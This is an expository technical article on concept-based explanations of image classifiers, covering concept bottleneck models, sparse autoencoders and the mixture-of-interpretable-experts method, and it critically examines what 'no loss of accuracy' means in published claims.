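# Explaining an image classifier with concepts chosen for each image, and whether its accuracy survives

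## Classifiers, concepts and three meanings of "no loss of accuracy"

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as a species of bird, or "benign" or "malignant" for a skin lesion. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights. Researchers call these networks black boxes because nobody can read the reason for a prediction from the weights. Several groups have tried to re-express trained black boxes in terms of concepts, which are properties of an image that a person can recognise, such as the shape of a beak or the pigment network of a mole. Some of their methods use different concepts for different images, and the groups report little or no loss of accuracy. Nobody can check that claim until "no loss" is defined, because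 it can mean at least three things, and a method may achieve one without the others.

### Encoder, head and concept

A trained classifier splits into two parts. The encoder, written Φ, turns an image x into a vector Φ(x) of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the embedding or the representation. The head, written h, turns that vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The whole black box is f(x) = h(Φ(x)). The cut can fall at any layer. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) places it near the end of the network, because late layers respond to parts of objects while early ones respond to edges and textures. In many networks, a late cut also makes the head a plain weighted sum.

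In such a model, a concept is a direction c in the space of embeddings. Its score for an image x is the inner product ⟨Φ(x), c⟩ divided by ‖c‖², which measures how far the image's embedding Φ(x) extends along c. A method's concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts it can choose from.

One way to find a direction is to start from a named concept. For "stripes", for example, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, pass 50 pairs of images with and without stripes through the encoder and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to that boundary becomes the direction for "stripes". The example images need not come from the classifier's training data. Where no labelled examples exist, they use CLIP, a model that maps images and phrases into the same vector space, to get a direction from the word itself. This works for everyday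 properties such as "red" but is less reliable for specialist ones such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a melanoma.

Human labels for named concepts come from a few public datasets. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses all the datasets below, and most other work in the area uses at least one.

- CUB-200 holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 noisy attributes such as wing colour, which researchers usually clean and cut to 108 or 112.
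- Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) holds 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes.
- HAM10000 holds magnified photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant. It has no concept labels, so researchers learn eight concepts from a separate collection, Derm7pt.
- SIIM-ISIC is another skin-lesion collection, on which they test whether a model from HAM10000 transfers.

### Concepts found without labels

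The alternative is to find directions in the network's embeddings first and name them afterwards. Non-negative matrix factorisation does this by writing many embeddings as sums of a few shared parts. In *CRAFT* (2022), Fel, Picard and colleagues collect the images that a network assigns to one class, mistakes included, cut them into crops and stack the crops' embeddings as the rows of a matrix A. They then look for two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, whose product UWᵀ matches A as closely as possible. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry is negative, the parts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them recognisable to people. For the class "chain saw", the factorisation produced what look like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new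 image, W stays fixed and only the amounts of each concept are recalculated. The approximation always loses some of the information in A. When Zhang and colleagues used the approximation itself as the classifier, with 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2–5%.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a similar decomposition with a small neural network. One layer turns the embedding into a list of concept scores, which typically has more entries than the embedding has dimensions (*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, 2026). A constraint or penalty pushes most of the scores to zero, and another layer rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of the directions whose scores remain. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that clustering, principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and SAEs all minimise the same reconstruction error under different constraints.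 On four large vision models, the SAEs rebuilt embeddings more accurately than variants of non-negative factorisation that used equally few concepts per image.

They also found that an SAE's concepts depend on the random seed used in training, which is a serious weakness. When they retrained the same SAE from a different seed and matched each direction with its closest counterpart in the other run, the average cosine similarity for one common type of SAE was only about 0.5 (identical vocabularies would give 1). They read this, roughly, as half of the concepts surviving and half being new. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) derives the instability theoretically and proposes a more stable variant. Until such variants are standard, two explanations of the same photograph may cite different concepts even though the black box has not changed.

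### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes its prediction depend on concepts, which merely finding concepts in a network does not do. It computes a list of concept scores s(x) from the image, and a class predictor g computes the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is g(s(x)). A user can change a score, for instance by lowering the bone spur score when the apparent spur is an artefact, and see how the prediction changes.

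Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training a concept bottleneck model. The independent version fits g to the true concept labels, the sequential version fits g to the model's own concept scores, and the joint version trains both stages together on a weighted sum of class errors and concept errors. On the CUB birds, a standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test images, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the joint and sequential models were slightly more accurate than the standard network. This difference makes sense because radiologists use those same ten x-ray concepts when they assign the grade, whereas the 112 bird attributes may well omit something that separates two similar species. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based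 Sidechannel Models*, make the general point that a list of concepts rarely holds all the information a task needs, and whatever it omits cannot affect the prediction.

The original CBM needs concept labels on its training images. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues starts instead from a trained black-box classifier. It keeps the encoder frozen, computes concept scores from the embedding, and trains only a new linear head with few non-zero weights. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.8% on CUB and from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. On HAM10000, AUROC (the probability that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one) fell from 0.963 to 0.947 with only eight concepts. Newer designs follow the same approach but use different concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, extracts concepts from the black box's own representation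 and has a multimodal language model describe them.

To recover what the concepts miss, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual r, which takes the whole embedding as input. This hybrid post-hoc CBM predicts g(s(x)) + r(Φ(x)), and they train r only after fixing g. The residual raises accuracy to 61.0% on CUB and 68.0% on CIFAR-100, and AUROC to 0.962 on HAM10000. The displayed concept weights do not change, but part of the prediction now comes through a sidechannel, a route from image to class that bypasses the concepts.

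The size of a loss also depends on the baseline. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) uses a CUB-trained ResNet-18 from the same public collection as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but reports an accuracy of 76.7% for it, where the earlier paper reports 61.2%. It compares this higher baseline with the post-hoc CBM's score of 58.8% from the earlier paper, so the loss grows from 2.4 percentage points to 17.9.

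### One list for the class or one for the image

Every CBM gives different images different scores, but its explanation may still be the same for every image of a class if it consists of the concepts that matter for that class. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with the bay-breasted warbler. Their two baseline models give a class-level explanation, using one logical rule with one set of concepts for every photograph of the species. Their own method sends different photographs to different interpretable models. Its explanations are instance-specific and include a solid belly pattern for some warblers, a multicoloured back for others and grey legs for others again.

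If a branch hides a bird's belly, a class-level list of concepts still includes the belly pattern, but an instance-specific list can replace it with concepts for the back or legs. Schrodi and colleagues mention handling such occlusion as one benefit of a gate that switches concepts off for individual images.

However, a list that varies from image to image can still include concepts that aren't visible. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) warn in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model which scores concepts on the whole image may detect an elephant and then give "tusks" a high score when no tusks are in view. The CUB bird labels encourage the same error because Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow in the training data is labeled as having black wings. A warbler whose belly is hidden therefore gets the same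 belly label as the rest of its species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that knee x-rays with the same grade, by contrast, can have different concept labels. Because CUB's cleaned labels don't vary within a species, results on CUB are weaker evidence about instance-specific concepts than their frequency in the literature suggests.

### What "no loss" can mean

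Given a black box f, a concept-based model built from it, and a set of test images with known classes, "no loss of accuracy" can mean three things.

- Equal overall accuracy: both models are right on the same share of the whole test set.
- Equal accuracy on explained images: both are right equally often on those images that the interpretable part handles. The share of such images is the coverage.
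- Identical output: both return the same class for every image, including the images on which the black box is wrong. The share of images with matching outputs is the agreement, and this reading requires 100%.

Identical output implies the other two readings, but neither of them implies identical output. An example with ten images shows how much the three readings can differ. Suppose the black box is right on images 1 to 8 and wrong on 9 and 10, and that two models which are both wrong on an image choose the same wrong class.

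| Model | Images explained | Images it gets right | Right overall (black box: 8) | Right on explained images (black box) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–10 | 1–6, 9, 10 | 8 | 8 of 10 (8 of 10) | 6 of 10 |
| B | 1–5 | 1–6 | 6 | 5 of 5 (5 of 5) | 8 of 10 |
| C | 1–5 | 1–4, 6–9 | 8 | 4 of 5 (5 of 5) | 8 of 10 |
| D | 1–10 | 1–8 | 8 | 8 of 10 (8 of 10) | 10 of 10 |

Model A is as accurate as the black box, but their predictions differ on four images. Model B matches the black box's accuracy on the images it explains but is much less accurate on the rest. Comparing its 100% on the five explained images with the black box's 80% on all images is misleading, because the black box also scores 100% on those five. In model C, the unexplained part offsets an error in the explained part, so the error isn't visible in the total. Only model D has no loss of accuracy in every sense of the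 phrase.

The published claims do not all use the same meaning of "no loss of accuracy". Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe converting a network "without sacrificing model performance", and their evidence is performance over whole test sets. They compare outputs image by image only between the hybrid and its own bottleneck. Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy for their interpretable models together with a coverage of at least 90%. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement, which they call fidelity, separately from accuracy.

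In real systems too, models with equal accuracy can disagree on many images. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. A statistical test distinguished only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the share of test images on which copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound figure calls for some caution because measured accuracy on that dataset varied by up to 16% between copies of one network, and the test could not distinguish even those copies.

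Training a model to imitate the black box does not make the two agree completely either. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained a student network on CIFAR-100 to copy the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture. With little data to copy from, the student became more accurate than the teacher, so the two must have disagreed on some images. More data raised agreement and lowered the student's accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured agreement on several datasets and also found it below 100% every time.

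Agreement rates need a baseline, because accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of cases by chance, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). So 85% agreement between a concept-based model and such a black box is little evidence that the model reproduces that particular network. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a control student on a different teacher and check how often it agrees with the original teacher. Only agreement above that level is evidence of copying.

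## Dividing the images among several interpretable models

A concept-based model can be less accurate than the black box because one simple rule has to fit every image. Ghosh and colleagues drop that requirement. They hypothesize that a trained black box encodes several interpretable models, each valid for a different part of the data. Their method, "route, interpret, repeat", extracts these models one at a time and leaves the images that fit none of them to an uninterpreted network. They call each interpretable model an expert and the set a mixture of interpretable experts (MoIE).

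### Why one rule may not fit a whole class

Members of one class can look very different. A male bay-breasted warbler in breeding plumage has a black mask and a dark chestnut crown, throat and flanks, while one of the females in All About Birds' *Bay-breasted Warbler Photo Gallery* has only a hint of chestnut below the cheek. The Missouri Department of Conservation says that females, non-breeding males and immature males are hard to identify. A rule that requires a chestnut crown would miss many of these birds, and a rule loose enough to include them might also match similar species. Two rules, one for each kind of plumage, avoid this problem and can both be short.

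Simple models may also be good enough for some images even when they fail on others. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) pairs an interpretable model with a black box and defines the pair's "transparency" as the share of data the interpretable model handles, which is the same as coverage. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) extends the idea to any black box and reports that substituting the interpretable model sometimes doesn't reduce accuracy.

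In theory, such a division can improve accuracy. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, picture the data as a square of 36 cells. A complex model can label each cell 0 or 1 independently, so there are 2³⁶ possible models. If the 16 central cells form four blocks with one label each, a simple model needs only four labels for the centre and the complex model needs 20 for the rest, which leaves 2²⁴ possible combinations. With fewer candidates, training on limited data is less likely to produce a model that merely fits noise. Their bound on the error is tightest when the simple model handles some of the data but not all of it. However, the bound is loose and assumes that a perfect hybrid exists, so they say that experiments must determine the best share of data to give the simple model in a real application.

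Ghosh and colleagues go further by deriving several interpretable models from an existing black box. Others train an interpretable mixture directly, as Swamy et al. (2025) do in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*.

### Concept scores and the selector

The black box's encoder Φ stays frozen throughout. Ghosh and colleagues first train a function that turns the embedding of an image x into concept scores s(x). For birds and animals, they fit it to the annotated attributes. For skin lesions, they use linear directions learned from Derm7pt, as in the post-hoc CBM. They then discard every concept whose accuracy or AUROC on validation images is 0.7 or lower, because the embedding barely represents it.

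Each round k adds a selector πₖ and an expert gₖ, and both take only the concept scores as input. The selector is a small neural network that returns a number between 0 and 1. The finished model sends a new image to expert k if πₖ is at least 0.5 and otherwise passes it to the next round.

The selector gives no logical rule for its choice of expert, although the expert gives one for its prediction. A user can therefore read why expert 2 classified a photograph as a warbler, but not why the selector sent it to that expert.

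### Coverage and selective risk

Ghosh and colleagues train the selector and the expert of a round together. They want the expert to imitate the black box well on the images it receives, and to receive enough images. The coverage ζₖ is the average selector value over all training images. To get the selective risk, they multiply each image's loss by its selector value, average the results over all training images, and divide by the coverage. The following invented example shows the calculation for a first expert and four images.

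| Image | Selector value | Expert's loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The weighted losses average 0.1875 and the coverage is 0.5, so the selective risk is 0.375. The expert's plain average loss over the four images is 0.95. Without the division by coverage, the selector could reduce the loss to zero by sending no images to the expert. Even with the division, it could reduce the risk to 0.1 by sending only image 1. The method therefore sets a minimum coverage τ and penalizes coverage below it by λ · max(0, τ − ζₖ)², which grows with the shortfall. For the birds, τ is 0.2 for each of six experts.

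The procedure comes from SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that can decline to answer on some images. It also includes a second, equally weighted loss that measures the expert's error on all images, not just the selected ones. Without this loss, the selector might settle on a poor subset before the expert has learned anything useful.

Coverage during training can differ from the share of images that an expert handles later. If a selector returned 0.4 for every image, training coverage would be 40%, but the expert would handle no images because none would reach the threshold of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also count the test images that the experts handle.

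### The loss and the routing shares

An expert learns mainly by distillation, meaning it is trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. The main term of the loss compares the two models' class probabilities, after softening both so that the less likely classes also count. A smaller term compares the expert's prediction with the true class. The relative weight on imitation is 0.9 or 0.99, depending on the dataset and the black box. The two terms conflict when the black box misclassifies an image, so the expert is not trained purely to match it.

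Each image's loss in round k carries the weight πₖ × (1 − πₖ₋₁) × … × (1 − π₁). This is the probability that the image passes all the earlier experts and then goes to expert k. Suppose the first selector returns 0.3 for a photograph and the second returns 0.8:

- The first expert's share is 0.30.
- The second expert's share is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The share left for later rounds is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

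The shares add up to 1. During training, the photograph influences both experts, but it influences the second almost twice as much. After training, it goes only to the second expert, because 0.3 is below the threshold and 0.8 is above it.

### The residual becomes the next black box

After training expert gₖ, Ghosh and colleagues subtract its class scores from those of the current black box, fₖ₋₁, to get the residual rₖ = fₖ₋₁ − gₖ. The original black box is f₀. They then train a new head on the frozen encoder to approximate the residual, weighting each image by the probability that no expert has taken it so far. The resulting network, fₖ, is the black box for the next round. Each round takes little compute compared with training a full network because only the last few layers change.

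The subtraction complicates the claim that the experts together reproduce the original. The second expert imitates f₁, which approximates the original black box minus the first expert. Suppose the black box gives a photograph a score of 4 for one species and 3 for another, and the first expert gives 3 and 1. The differences are 1 and 2, so a second expert that imitated the difference perfectly would predict the second species, while the black box predicts the first. The true-class term in the loss discourages such reversals when the black box is right but does not rule them out.

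The rounds end once the experts cover at least 90% of the images, the accuracy of the final residual drops below 70%, or an expert would receive too few images for reliable training. For the birds, the procedure gave six experts with either of two black boxes, ResNet-101 (a convolutional network with 101 layers) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The animals needed four experts with ResNet-101 and six with the ViT, and the skin lesions needed six. Accuracy on the covered images stayed within four percentage points of the black box's overall accuracy (or 0.04 AUROC for medical images), but this compares the covered images with the full set.

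### How an expert yields a logical rule

Each expert is an entropy-based logic network, introduced in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021). This is a small neural network whose first layer filters out most concepts, separately for each class. The layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leading from concept j to get a total γⱼ. A softmax function, with a temperature T that the designer sets, turns these totals into shares αⱼ that sum to 1. Dividing every share by the largest one gives each concept an attention score, equal to exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/T). The layer multiplies each concept score by its attention score before using it.

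For example, three concepts with totals of 2, 1 and 0 receive attention scores of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 when T is 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the first. When T is 2, the scores are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, and the same cut-off keeps two concepts. Training encourages short lists by minimising the class error plus a multiple of the entropy, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has the entire share.

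To extract a rule, Barbiero and colleagues round the scores of the remaining concepts, and the network's output, to 0 or 1, so that every image becomes a row in a truth table. For each row with output 1, they join the concepts with AND, putting NOT before those that are absent. This gives a rule for that image, such as "solid belly AND grey legs AND NOT crested head". They then join these rules with OR to form a rule for the class, starting with those that fit the most images and adding more for as long as accuracy on validation images improves. Standard simplification shortens the result, so that "(A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)" becomes "A". They describe the finished rule as first-order logic because it is about all images.

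Rounding loses some information. If one bird scores 0.1 and 0.7 on two concepts and another scores 0.2 and 0.9, both produce the same row, although the network could classify them differently. The expert predicts from the unrounded scores, so the rule that describes it may not match its predictions on some images.

Ghosh and colleagues add a step that shortens the list for each image. They first keep only the concepts whose attention scores are in the top 1% for the predicted class, set the others to zero and check whether the expert still predicts that class. If it doesn't, they lower the cut-off by one percentile and try again. The first set of concepts that preserves the prediction goes into the rule.

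This procedure limits how specific the explanations are to each image. Each expert has one set of attention scores per class, which does not change with the image. If two photographs go to the same expert and receive the same class, their concept lists come from the same ranking, so the shorter list is part of the longer one. The images can still differ in how many concepts they need and in which of those concepts are present. A different ranking requires a different expert, so six experts allow at most six rankings for a species.

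### The rules for warblers, melanomas and horses

Ghosh and colleagues compare MoIE with CBMs that use a single logic network of the same kind. The table shows the warbler example alongside two other classes and lists concepts that distinguish the experts' rules.

| Class | Rule from a single model | Rules from different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bay-breasted warbler | The same concepts for every photograph | Expert 1: solid belly pattern. Expert 2: multicoloured back. Expert 4: grey legs. |
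| Malignant lesion in HAM10000 | Atypical pigment network and blue-whitish veil, among others | Expert 3: regression structures with blue-whitish veil. Expert 5: irregular streaks and irregular dots and globules, among others. |
| Horse in AwA2 | The same concepts for every photograph | Expert 4: smelly. Expert 5: long neck and fields. |

The melanoma rules are the most persuasive of these. Regression structures are scar-like or blue-grey areas where part of the tumour has receded, and irregular streaks are lines at its edge. A malignant lesion may have one without the other, so a dermatologist could plausibly cite different signs for different patients. The use of "smelly" is less persuasive because a smell isn't visible in a photograph. The network can only infer it from something else in the picture, and readers can't tell from the rule what that is.

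The warbler rules have another weakness. CUB's cleaned labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so if the concept scores matched them perfectly, every bay-breasted warbler would have identical scores, go to the same expert and get the same rule. Rules for the same species can differ only where the scores depart from the labels. Some departures may be informative, such as a lower score for belly pattern when the belly is hidden, but others are errors, and readers can't tell from the rules which are which.

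Some of the rules are also too long to read. With ResNet-101 as the black box, one bird expert used 105 of the 108 concepts, and an expert used about 80 on average to explain a rhinoceros auklet. With the ViT, the average for that species was six. For weasels, a ResNet-101 expert used about 80 of AwA2's 85 attributes. A list that includes nearly the whole vocabulary explains little, even if it differs from one image to the next. Whether MoIE gives a usable explanation therefore depends heavily on the black box it starts from.

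Ghosh and colleagues' method selects concepts from lists that people drew up beforehand, although they write that it "identifies" them. HAM10000 itself needs no explicit concept annotation, as they say, but its concepts come from the annotated Derm7pt collection. The advantage of selection is that every concept has a name from the start, unlike the directions that matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder finds. But an image that depends on something missing from the list either goes to the residual or receives a rule built from other concepts.

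### Are the chosen concepts sufficient?

To test whether the selected concepts hold enough information for the prediction, Ghosh and colleagues use the completeness score. It comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The calculation starts with the scores v(x) of the concepts under test. A small neural network, Γ, learns to turn these scores back into an embedding, and the black box's own unchanged head h classifies the result. The completeness score η compares the resulting accuracy with that of the complete black box f:

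η = (max over Γ of P[y = argmax h(Γ(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a)

Here y is the true class, P is the share of validation images for which the statement in brackets is true, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they allow the same accuracy as the full embedding. Yeh and colleagues keep the original head, so the score applies to one particular black box and they don't need to train a new classifier.

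The score applies to a set of concepts, and removing a single concept can change it abruptly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether the number of features present is odd, where each feature is present half of the time. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess, so the score is 0, and it rises to 1 once the last feature is included.

Despite its purpose, the score does not measure agreement with the black box. Both accuracies in the formula refer to the true classes, so a set of concepts can score 1 while the reconstructed predictions differ from the black box's on many images. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) instead analyses how well a concept predicts the black box's own output. For one binary concept c and a black box f with two possible outputs, both coded as −1 or +1, it derives the value

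½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. Suppose half of all lesions have a veil, and the black box predicts "malignant" for 90% of those with a veil and 20% of those without. The conditional averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the result is 0.85. This is the success rate of someone who always guesses the black box's more common answer for each group, 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other.

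On the bird images with the ViT, Ghosh and colleagues found that MoIE's ten most important concepts had a completeness score of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the top ten from a single logic network on a post-hoc CBM. If the black box's validation accuracy was close to its test accuracy of 92%, these scores correspond to about 83% and 69% of images classified correctly.

The comparison may favour the mixture, though. Each of the six experts can have its own top ten concepts for a species, so the mixture can use up to 60 different concepts where the single model has ten. This flexibility is the purpose of a mixture, but the higher score might come partly from the larger total vocabulary. A single model with an equally large vocabulary would be a useful control. Γ is also a flexible network that can exploit any pattern in the scores, even one unrelated to the concepts' names.

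### Setting the top ten concepts to zero

Ghosh and colleagues also tested how strongly the predictions depend on the most important concepts by setting the ten with the highest attention scores to zero. Accuracy on the birds, again with the ViT, dropped by 53% for MoIE, 42% for the post-hoc CBM with a logic network and 28% for the sequential CBM with a logic network. In their view, the larger drop shows that MoIE's concepts are faithful to the prediction and more specific to each image.

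The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. A larger drop in accuracy shows that MoIE relies more heavily on its top ten concepts than the other models do on theirs, but a model can rely on a few concepts without varying them between images. If a single model applied the same three-concept rule to every warbler, setting its top ten concepts to zero would remove the entire rule, and accuracy would collapse even though the explanation never varied. Conversely, a model that uses a different 60 concepts for each image might lose little accuracy. The drop therefore measures how concentrated a model's reliance is. For example, the ViT-based expert that needed about six concepts for a rhinoceros auklet would lose its whole explanation if its top ten concepts were set to zero.

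Zero means that a concept is absent, so setting "grey legs" to zero marks the legs as not grey rather than leaving their colour unspecified. A bird without any of its ten most typical features may resemble nothing in the training data, which could account for part of the drop. The selectors also take the concept scores as input, so if the zeros reach them too, they may send an image to an expert that was never trained to handle it.

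A more direct test of instance-specificity would be to set expert 1's top ten concepts to zero for the images that go to expert 2. If the concepts are specific to each group of images, this should reduce accuracy much less than removing expert 2's own top ten. Comparing only models that use about the same number of concepts per image would control for concentration.

### The chest x-ray version

*Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023) applies the method to 220,763 frontal chest x-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. It treats each of five conditions as a separate yes-or-no question. The 107 concepts name anatomical sites and findings. Software identifies them in radiology reports, so they describe individual patients, whereas the cleaned bird labels describe whole species.

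The rules for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, show the advantage most clearly. For all four example x-rays, the single logic network used the concepts "left pleura" (the membrane around the left lung) and "pleura" with no side specified. In the mixture, one expert used "right pleura" and the unspecified "pleura", and another used only the unspecified "pleura". Fluid can collect on either side, so a single list for the whole condition will be wrong about the side for some patients.

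Because disease was rare, early experts tended to cover all the x-rays that showed a condition, so the method could not produce different rules for the condition's different forms. Ghosh and colleagues therefore set separate minimum coverages for x-rays with and without the condition, in proportion to the size of each group.

They report AUROC for the experts alone and with the final residual. Results for three of the conditions are below, with coverage in brackets.

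| Model | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One logic network | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| One logic network with a residual | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Several experts, covered images only | 0.93 (90%) | 0.80 (97%) | 0.91 (93%) |
| Several experts with final residual | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The experts alone match or exceed the black box on all five conditions, but their scores exclude the images that the selectors left to the residual, on which the black box also does poorly. When all images are included, the mixture scores 0.01 below the black box on these three conditions and almost the same as a single logic network with a residual. The x-ray results are therefore little evidence that several experts preserve more accuracy than one expert plus a residual. However, the mixture gives more varied explanations and uses an uninterpreted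 component for only a minority of the images, whereas a post-hoc CBM with a residual uses one for every image.

Ghosh and colleagues also moved the experts for three of the conditions to CheXpert, a collection of x-rays from Stanford that has no concept labels. They used the original model to generate provisional concept labels for some of the new images and trained a new concept predictor on those labels. They then fine-tuned the first three experts and their selectors on 2.5% to 15% of the training data. For effusion and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the experts beat a black box fine-tuned on the same data by about 5% on average. With 2.5% of the data, fine-tuning the experts took about 0.0065 trillion operations, compared with 776 trillion for fine-tuning the black box.

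Both comparisons give the experts an advantage. Ghosh and colleagues retrained the black box's whole encoder, which accounts for most of the computation. Retraining only its head would have been a closer match. They also left out the later experts because those handle harder images, so the transferred experts cover only a selected part of the new collection.

### Does the black box really contain these experts?

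Even a very accurate mixture wouldn't prove the original hypothesis. Simple models can often approximate a complicated function piece by piece, as short straight lines approximate a curve, even if the function has no parts. The division also may not be unique. Ferry and colleagues show four hybrids that draw the boundary between the simple and the complex model in different places but give identical predictions for every input, so test accuracy can't identify the right boundary.

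Ghosh and colleagues ran their method with five random seeds and found that accuracy barely changed. The same runs could show whether the same warblers are grouped together each time. If they are, the groups probably reflect something in the black box or the concept scores. If the groups change from run to run, they are better understood as one of many convenient ways to divide the images.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Do ResNets Route?*, where they looked for a similar division inside ordinary networks. Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to the representation from the previous block. They switched off the corrections in an eight-block ResNet in all 256 possible combinations and recorded the outputs for 10,000 photographs. From these outputs, they calculated how much each group of blocks contributes beyond what its smaller subgroups explain. The most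 influential groups varied with the image and the predicted class, though images had a core in common.

This gives the hypothesis some support, because one network can depend on different internal components for different images. But the division is gradual, since every block runs for every image and the weaker contributions still affect the decision, particularly in a deeper network with 16 blocks. The components are also groups of blocks, and the study doesn't connect them with concepts such as belly patterns.

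Yan and colleagues found that the complexity of the contributions changed little with the difficulty of the image. This counts against a further claim by Ghosh and colleagues, that the images left for later rounds need progressively more complicated interpretable models. The concept counts for MoIE are mixed evidence for that claim. With the ViT, expert 2 used 25 concepts on average to explain an Arctic tern and expert 6 used 58, but to explain an antelope, expert 3 used about ten and expert 5 only four.

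## Switching concepts on and off for each image

A mixture of experts varies its explanations by sending images to different models. Several other methods use one classifier and one large concept vocabulary for all images, but only some of the concepts for each image. A gate sets the scores of the other concepts to zero, which removes them from both the prediction and the explanation. This approach has no uninterpreted residual, so coverage is 100%, and its accuracy on the whole test set can be compared fairly with the black box's.

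### Why sparse weights are not enough

The sparse linear head of a post-hoc CBM already limits each class to a few concepts. Panousis and colleagues object that this selects the same set of concepts for every image in a class, and that someone has to tune the selection cut-off for each task.

Another problem, according to Schrodi and colleagues, is that the short concept lists of many classes add up to a long one. A classifier compares the scores of all classes, so a concept that matters to any of them can affect the result. They counted these concepts in Label-free CBM, a post-hoc model that gets its vocabulary from a language model instead of human labels. An average prediction involved 4,238 of 4,521 concepts on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and practically all 212 on CUB. The weights don't prevent this because the similarity between an embedding and a concept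 direction is almost never exactly zero. Deleting a concept for every image would shorten the lists but lower accuracy, because the classifier needs that concept for some images.

### A switch for every concept and image

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, start from CLIP and keep both its image encoder and its text encoder frozen. For an image x and a vocabulary of M phrases, they compute M cosine similarities, s(x), between the image's embedding and those of the phrases. A linear layer W could predict the class from these directly. They first multiply each similarity by a switch, zₘ, that is either 0 or 1, so the class scores are

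W(z(x) ⊙ s(x)),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The probability that concept m is on depends on the image:

qₘ(x) = σ(⟨Φ(x), vₘ⟩).

Here vₘ is a learned vector for concept m, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A Bernoulli variable is 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise. The model learns a vector for each concept rather than a switch for each training image, so it can also set the switches for new images.

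Training minimises the following sum over all images:

class error + β Σₘ [qₘ ln(qₘ/α) + (1 − qₘ) ln((1 − qₘ)/(1 − α))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between qₘ and α, the probability that a concept is on before the model processes the image. Panousis and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0001, so nearly every concept is off by default. A concept with a probability of 0.01 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of about 8. After multiplication by β, a concept at 0.9 adds only 0.0008 to the loss, but 300 of them add 0.24. Keeping a concept on lowers the total loss only if it reduces the class error by more than the divergence term it adds.

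A random switch has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation. Random switches could also give the same photograph two different explanations. In later work, the group avoids this by treating a concept as on whenever its probability exceeds 0.05.

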